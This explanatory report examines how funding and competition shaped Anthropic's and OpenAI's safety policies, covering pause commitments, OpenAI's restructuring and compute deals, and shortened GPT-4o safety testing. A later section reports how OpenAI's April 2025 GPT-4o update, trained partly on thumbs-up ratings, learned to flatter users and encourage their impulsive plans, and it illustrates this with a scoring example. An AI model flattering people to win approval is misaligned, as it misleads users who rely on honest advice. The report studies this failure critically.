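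Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The looser second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, concludes that Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle all along, though many people believed that the promise to pause was binding.

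In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company no longer makes a general promise to pause. It promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
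| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

Neither promise applies when several developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless. The pressure to race is strongest then, and Anthropic has left itself free to proceed.

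Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it activated in May 2025. But it no longer commits unilaterally to defending its models against theft by hostile states, and instead recommends this to the whole industry. It also added promises to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including any models in internal use that pose significant extra risks, and to maintain a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that work on these goals can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

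Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company cannot make AI safe alone. It says that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone, Futurism reports.

Anthropic added in its announcement that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them. It also cited political hostility to regulation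 and the difficulty of meeting the strictest security standards without government help.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has described enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. He was arguing for the change that his account supports, but the account is rare first-hand evidence that the prospect of a pause can influence a developer's assessment of danger.

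Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to the pressure Amodei described that month. But competition is central to Anthropic's own explanation, and the company would lose customers as well as influence if it fell behind.

Williams and Freund think that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They expect a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release to attract less scrutiny from journalists and perhaps regulators than breaking a public promise to pause would have. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Still, on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic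 would pause.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the developers for the situation that Anthropic now cites to justify the change. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should be campaigning harder for strong rules. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

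### The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

Anthropic expects AI to advance quickly and wants at least one leading developer to prioritize safety. It argues that safety researchers need the largest models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques do not work on smaller models. Buying access to another company's model is not enough, since researchers also have to retrain models and study their internal workings. If advanced AI turns out to be impossible to control, Anthropic believes it will need large models to show this convincingly, and could then help make the case for a halt.

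In this plan, commercial success pays for models that few charities could afford and gives Anthropic influence over other companies and governments. The company hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to have better safeguards.

The research argument is a stronger reason to stay close to the frontier than to lead it. A model a few months behind the best would let researchers study most of the same problems, and Anthropic's stated fear in 2023 was of falling far behind. Much of the reason to lead is commercial, because a company a few months behind might struggle to pay for its next model if customers pay mainly for the best one.

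The evidence for Anthropic's influence on written policies is fairly good. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in their rules for managing catastrophic risks.

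Anthropic may not have caused all of this. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that pressure from regulators could also have led the companies to adopt similar policies. The research group METR was also promoting the idea in 2023, so other developers might have taken it up without Anthropic's example. By going first, Anthropic probably made the others move sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

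The timing also weakens the claim that influence requires the best model. Anthropic's clearest success in changing other companies' behaviour was the policy it published in September 2023, when its most capable model, Claude 2, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. A company with no large model of its own might still have had much less effect.

Competitors have mostly followed Anthropic on measures that cost little, but its influence seems weak on measures that would slow a company down. Some competitors now use filters that block help with biological weapons, similar to those Anthropic says it introduced at reasonable cost. The new laws require developers to publish safety plans, which Anthropic was already doing. Neither its example nor its lobbying has led to a general commitment to stop when safeguards fall short, and Anthropic has now withdrawn its own commitment.

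Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what would happen if Anthropic fell behind. Karnofsky expects a pause by Anthropic alone to encourage other developers and help them raise money and recruit staff. If its customers moved to OpenAI and Google, AI would progress almost as fast, under companies that Anthropic considers less careful. But that argument depends on the speed of those companies being fixed. Brin's call for Google to move faster after the preview of Claude Mythos suggests that Anthropic's own products can affect it.

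## OpenAI's fundraising and the promises attached to it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. Its founders wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return for investors. By 2019, donations could not pay for the compute it wanted. Its fundraising since then has given investors, employees and suppliers a stake in its decisions. They cannot dictate those decisions, but they have made some choices much harder for OpenAI than others.

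### The profit cap of 2019

A charity cannot sell shares, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the control of its non-profit board. OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit.

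The cap on investors' returns was meant to stop a few investors from keeping most of the wealth if OpenAI succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also wanted to prevent the pursuit of profit from overriding safety. The directors' duty was to the company's mission, and most of them could not own a stake in the business. OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit.

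The cap itself did little to protect safety. An investor whose return is capped at 100 times the original stake still wants the company to grow until the return reaches that level, so the cap would have changed hardly any decisions about prices, release dates or testing. Protection from commercial pressure depended on whether the board was willing and able to overrule the managers.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

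On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that the directors had come to distrust him but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. HRKatha, a news site about personnel management, attributed the dismissal to disagreements over how fast to develop AI and make money from it. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI found a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, after Altman had returned. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that the directors were trying to slow OpenAI down, but it tested whether they could remove a chief executive against the wishes of people with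 money at stake.

Employees had a lot of money at stake that week. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its April valuation of about $28 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price.

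Microsoft offered jobs at matching pay to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and late on 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that plans for the sale soon resumed, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of shares and possibly more.

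Many of the employees who threatened to leave stood to become rich from the share sale, and they had good reason to think that Altman's return would rescue it. Nobody has established how many would have signed the letter without that incentive. Many employees admired Altman, the board barely explained its decision, and it is hard to refuse to sign a letter that most colleagues have signed. Microsoft's job offer also made leaving less risky. Comparing signing rates between employees who owned many shares and those who owned few might have separated these motives, but nearly everyone signed, so there was little difference to explain.

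Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, which made the board's legal power hard to use. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure from profit incentives. They had a reason to blame the system because they had lost the dispute, but the board's reversal of the dismissal within five days supports their argument.

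### SoftBank's condition and the end of the cap

Later investors wrote their demands into contracts. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round. SoftBank said in its announcement that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

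OpenAI was already planning to restructure when SoftBank made its offer. SoftBank's condition added a deadline, and OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion in funding if it missed it. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the non-profit's control. Former employees objected, and in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would stay in control.

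OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025, two months before the deadline. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and the profit caps were removed. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. Under an agreement with Delaware, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee can stop a release.

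Investors got ordinary shares with no upper limit on their value, and through their funding they had helped set the schedule for the change, but they did not get control, because public officials with no stake in the company had to approve it. The new safeguards have the same weakness as those of 2019 because they depend on directors being willing to refuse revenue. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

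### The compute deals

OpenAI's agreements with four compute suppliers became public in the seven weeks before the conversion. Companies often state the size of such deals in gigawatts of power.

| Supplier and date | Announced or reported size | Supplier's shares that day | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 10 September 2025 | About $300 billion of computing power over about five years | Up 36% | Some capacity in Texas in use since 2025; most of the contract falls in 2027 or later |
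| Nvidia, 22 September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts of systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI | Up 4% | Nvidia committed $30 billion instead |
| AMD, 6 October 2025 | 6 gigawatts of chips, with OpenAI able to earn up to 160 million AMD shares | Up 24% | First gigawatt scheduled for the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom, 13 October 2025 | 10 gigawatts of chips designed with OpenAI; no price given | Up 10% | First systems scheduled for the second half of 2026, the last for 2029 |

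The dates for AMD and Broadcom are the companies' original schedules, which do not prove that any chips arrived.

AMD's rise is the easiest to attribute to OpenAI, because the Nasdaq gained less than 1% that day. The deal added more than $60 billion to AMD's market value before AMD had delivered any of the chips. OpenAI also stood to profit from investors' enthusiasm, because it could receive up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as it installed chips and AMD's share price passed a series of targets, the highest of which was $600. At that price, all the shares together would be worth $96 billion, which OpenAI could use to pay for the chips.

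The other price moves are harder to interpret. Broadcom announced its deal on a day when the Nasdaq rose more than 2% because US tariff threats against China had eased. Oracle's shares jumped the day after it reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, and most of the rise came before The Wall Street Journal named OpenAI as the customer behind about $300 billion of it. Many buyers therefore did not know how much of that revenue depended on one unprofitable company.

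A signed order gives investors real information about future sales, so a rise in share price after one does not prove that hype misled them. Nvidia's announcement deserves more suspicion because it was a non-binding letter of intent. Nvidia's market value rose by about $170 billion that day, more than the maximum it proposed to invest. Five months later, it agreed to invest less than a third of that maximum.

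A higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money for data centres. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds two weeks after its shares jumped and went on to borrow heavily. 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026) reported that Oracle's shares fell more than 9% to below $100 on 4 December 2026, having halved since the start of the year. Anyone who had bought at the close on the day of the jump had lost about 70%, and Oracle still had its debt and unfinished data centres.

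### Money that returns to its supplier

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, as Google and Amazon have done with Anthropic. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By March OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. These appear to be two stages of one round, since the later valuation equals the earlier one plus the $122 billion raised. If so, Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power or chips for OpenAI's use, promised about two thirds of the round.

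Microsoft reported $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of its total, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Even if OpenAI had paid all of that revenue to Microsoft, it would still have needed investors' money for its staff and other suppliers. Money from SoftBank or Amazon can therefore end up as Microsoft's revenue, which helps justify both Microsoft's share price and the value of its stake in OpenAI.

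Defenders of the arrangement see it as ordinary vendor finance. Makers of aircraft, cars and telephone equipment have long lent customers the money to buy their products. A chip maker also understands the market better than most banks, and taking shares in a promising customer can work much like giving it a discount. On this view, the arrangement is harmless if people outside the companies involved eventually pay for the product.

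Business customers now provide most of OpenAI's sales, up from 30%, according to Ryan in the NTV report *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, and the report relays an estimate that it will use up $45 billion of cash. Together, these figures imply spending of about $80 billion, with customers paying for roughly 44% and investors for the rest. The split is approximate because revenue is not quite the same as cash received.

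The vendor-finance defence therefore holds for a little under half of OpenAI's spending in 2026. The rest depends on future customers. The telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to customers in the late 1990s and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers went bankrupt. Nvidia and Amazon run a similar risk with OpenAI, although they are richer and bought shares, which OpenAI does not have to repay. Competitors may also build more when they see such financing raise a supplier's sales.

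### Missed targets in April 2026

On 27 April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year, after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had also failed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. According to Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*, chief financial officer Sarah Friar had told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

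Shares in SoftBank, which owned about 11% of OpenAI, fell 9.9% in Tokyo the next day. Roytburg (2026) reported that afternoon, in *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, that Oracle had fallen roughly 5% and the cloud company CoreWeave 7% in New York, while the Nasdaq had lost more than 1%. The companies that depended most on OpenAI fell much further than the market, which suggests that investors had been valuing them partly on OpenAI's promises.

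OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait". Munster, an investor whose firm owns OpenAI shares, pointed out that the report did not make clear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary forecasts or its more ambitious "stretch" targets. He also said the size of OpenAI's computing contracts depended on its growth. If he is right, slower sales would reduce what OpenAI owes, but its suppliers would be left with capacity that OpenAI no longer needed. Roytburg put OpenAI's planned spending on compute at about $600 billion.

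### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was approaching $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing investor documents, reported that it was close to $50 billion. Both figures were run rates for roughly the same date, not forecasts for the year. Some journalists nevertheless treated the difference as a collapse in sales. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink*, wrote that OpenAI had cut its revenue expectations for 2026 by $20 billion.

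Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that most of the gap comes from accounting. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so someone recalculated OpenAI's figure using Anthropic's method and arrived at about $70 billion.

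Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* gives a different explanation. It says that investors took an August estimate of $40 billion, heard that revenue had grown by about 70%, and multiplied. The two accounts disagree about who made the calculation, but both can be roughly right if the August estimate also counted partners' sales in full:

partners' sales counted in full: $40 billion × 1.7 = $68 billion

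OpenAI's share only: $29 billion × 1.7 = $50 billion

The $29 billion in the second line is calculated backwards from $50 billion, and it fits the $10 billion of revenue OpenAI reportedly booked in the third quarter. A run rate that climbs steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over three months averages about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter.

Oracle's shares fell 5.5% and CoreWeave's fell 8% on 8 October, although OpenAI's sales had not changed, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. The Nasdaq was already falling before the report appeared and ended the day down 1.25%. Part of the reaction was reasonable, because OpenAI cannot pay its suppliers with money that its partners keep. Even so, the episode is good evidence that a headline number calculated to make one company look comparable with another can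 move a lot of capital.

### Fundraising and pressure at the end of 2026

Doubts about AI spending soon affected OpenAI's fundraising. Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation* reports that the company set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target during a sell-off in AI shares. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In early December it was still trying to reach $20 billion.

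OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and then postponed it, probably until 2027. In September Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and cited safety concerns, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI also paused some of its training and withdrew a model that had failed its safety standards, so its need for money did not determine every decision that year. But delaying the listing left it dependent on private investors just as they were becoming more cautious.

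On 3 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Hindustan Times carried the report as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which attributes much of the slowdown to GPT-6.2, a new model that had disappointed users. Sales had surged after GPT-6 launched in September. OpenAI was promoting both models and seeking money during roughly the same three months, so the contrast suggests that customers respond more to a model's quality than to its publicity.

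CoreWeave's shares lost 12% the following day. Investors also learned that day that Nvidia was likely to miss a deadline for filing its accounts, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). But CoreWeave had already dropped about 7% in overnight trading, probably before the Nvidia report appeared, so OpenAI's slowdown likely accounts for much of the loss. Anthropic's shares closed 4% higher, which suggests that investors had not simply lost faith in AI. Some may have expected OpenAI's difficulties to help its main rival.

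On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo that a public company would face more scrutiny of its business results and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. According to US press reports relayed by NTV, managers also asked staff to prioritize projects that would soon earn money over attracting more users. The memo is direct evidence that a planned share sale can shorten a developer's planning horizon. Research with a distant or uncertain payoff could suffer, possibly including some safety research, though the reported passages do not mention it.

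### The argument over a bubble

People who describe AI investment as a bubble mean that prices have risen beyond what future profits could justify. Altman himself said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Those who see a bubble can point to OpenAI, which by December 2026 had committed to buying about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is almost $190 billion a year, more than five times its expected revenue for 2026. OpenAI has told investors that revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027, which would still be far less than the annual commitment.

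OpenAI has some protection. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Its payments for computing power probably start below their average and rise over time, and Munster expects contracts to shrink if growth disappoints. Its revenue also comes from products that millions of people and many large companies use, which was not true of the weakest internet companies of the late 1990s. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at the trading company Capital.com, told Bloomberg in *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* that investors feared weak sales would reduce investment.

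A bubble can speed up AI progress even if investors lose their money. The chips they buy will train models whether or not the shares keep their value, just as the cables laid during the telecoms boom carried traffic long after their owners went bankrupt. But chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, so the effect would fade sooner than it did with cables. A sudden loss of confidence would slow the building of new data centres. The smaller funding round that OpenAI settled for in November 2026 was a mild example of such a loss.

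The same doubts can make a developer hurry before any collapse. OpenAI's sales rose with one model and stalled with the next, so its most obvious way to keep its promises to suppliers and investors is to release a better model soon.

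## Release deadlines and user growth in the case of GPT-4o

A company that needs a better product soon may give its safety testers less time. If it also needs more users, it may train the product to please them. Critics have accused OpenAI of doing both with GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 and used it as ChatGPT's main model for over a year.

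### One week of safety tests

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for safety before releasing them. That December it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The rules allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o was the first major test of these rules.

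The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

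OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week was enough time to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that OpenAI should not work that way again. He had anticipated the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to book evaluators in several cities.

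The Post's account is reliable on its main point, because the representative confirmed the one-week schedule even while defending OpenAI. The fallback plan also suggests that the leaders cared a great deal about the date, since they had prepared to launch a different version but apparently not to postpone the launch.

There is much less evidence that the hurry made GPT-4o more dangerous. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass its safety tests. OpenAI later reported low risk in three of the four categories it had tested and a borderline medium score for persuasion. It said that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the company also delayed the model's voice feature for further safety tests.

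Google's annual developer conference began the day after the launch. OpenAI may well have wanted to attract attention before Google did, but this is an inference from the timing. The Post's sources described pressure to meet the date but did not explain why OpenAI chose it.

### The departures of May 2024

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to prevent catastrophes caused by AI systems far more capable than existing ones. OpenAI then moved the team's work to other parts of the company.

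Leike explained his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. This is direct testimony from a senior manager that products were taking priority over safety. But he was describing a conflict that had lasted for months, and a different team ran the GPT-4o tests. He joined Anthropic later that month, so his criticism also suited his next employer.

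Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and had been absent from the company since Altman's return, so the failed dismissal probably explains his exit better than the launch does. He said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates. He left too early to see the GPT-4o tests, but his account suggests that the hurry in May was not an isolated case.

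### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) found that statement thin but praised a longer one published a few days later, which he compared to the report engineers write after a system failure.

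The longer statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

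For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Training on approval can produce flattery because people usually rate an answer before they know how good it is. Someone who shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw may well prefer praise to criticism, and give the praise a thumbs-up. That rating stays in the data even if the business fails a year later. The ratings don't show whether users liked an answer because it was useful or because it was pleasant, so training rewards both.

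OpenAI hasn't published its scoring formula, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can change the result:

score = main signal + *w* × user approval

Here *w* is the weight that engineers give to users' approval.

| Answer to the business plan | Main signal | User approval | Score if *w* = 0.2 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
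| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.50 |

The honest answer scores higher, and the model learns to give it, until the weight *w* exceeds 0.5. Praise then scores higher, so the model learns to flatter even if nobody at the company wants it to.

OpenAI then tested the update offline on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

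The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to win that approval was likely to do well whether or not its advice had improved.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI's measurements were favourable, so it had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back the update. It released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

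OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user data looked good.

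OpenAI's account is direct evidence that user approval outweighed the testers' doubts. It does not mention revenue, growth or competitors, and a company can reasonably treat approval as a sign that its product is useful. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that people in the A/B test had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. It also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had warned staff of intense competition and shared a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is direct evidence of a growth target, but it came six months after the update. OpenAI also quickly withdrew the updated version even though users had liked it in testing, which is evidence that it did not seek approval regardless of the consequences.

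### Less time for testing

Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Its sources, eight people familiar with the tests, also described them as less thorough and short of resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and a current tester called the new schedule "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

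Part of the reduction may be reasonable. GPT-4 was a large advance, but by 2025 OpenAI could often improve its models without a major new training run, and a small change to a familiar model needs less testing than a new model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also explains that the company was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Neither point addresses the complaint that the tests had become less thorough.

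When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework. A former employee told the newsletter that it was hard, even from inside the company, to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety and whether it had kept those promises. City AM linked the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. That explanation is plausible, but the shorter schedule alone doesn't prove it, because a company might also have found faster ways to run the tests.

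### The clause about rivals

OpenAI published the updated framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times story. The framework applies to dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability would make existing dangers of this kind significantly worse, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Before releasing either, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

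A section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with a competitor that develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that kind of danger, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did.
- It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
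- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a competitor's model without safeguards would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. For example, if anyone could already get detailed help with a biological weapon from another company's chatbot, blocking the same help in ChatGPT would prevent fewer attacks while still inconveniencing biologists with legitimate questions.

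This argument is weaker if several companies apply it in turn. Each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer and truthfully say that it had added little to the existing risk. A second dangerous model could also reach people who had never used the first, and ChatGPT has far more users than most of its competitors. OpenAI's condition about overall risk addresses these problems, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

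Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". This contrast is somewhat misleading, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Experts disagreed about the changes, and several praised OpenAI for publishing its rules voluntarily.

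The clause shows that a competitor's behaviour can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires of itself. It is less certain that the motive is commercial. The clause would help OpenAI avoid losing customers to a less cautious company, but OpenAI's stated reason is about risk, and Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception at the time.

The clause may change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. The existing version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model as Critical for the first time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had by then introduced monitoring that increased its compute use by about 20%. That is a considerable increase for a company so short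 of computing power.

The 2025 framework also stopped covering persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had scored highest. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk through other policies. This change probably didn't cause the flattering update that followed nine days later, because the old persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's opinions, not whether it praised them too much.

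### Attachment to GPT-4o and the lawsuits

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and the company quickly restored the model for paying customers. On 13 February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. It said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*.

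If the 0.1% refers to all of ChatGPT's users, it is at least half a million people, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The share was also higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, because free users had lost access in August.

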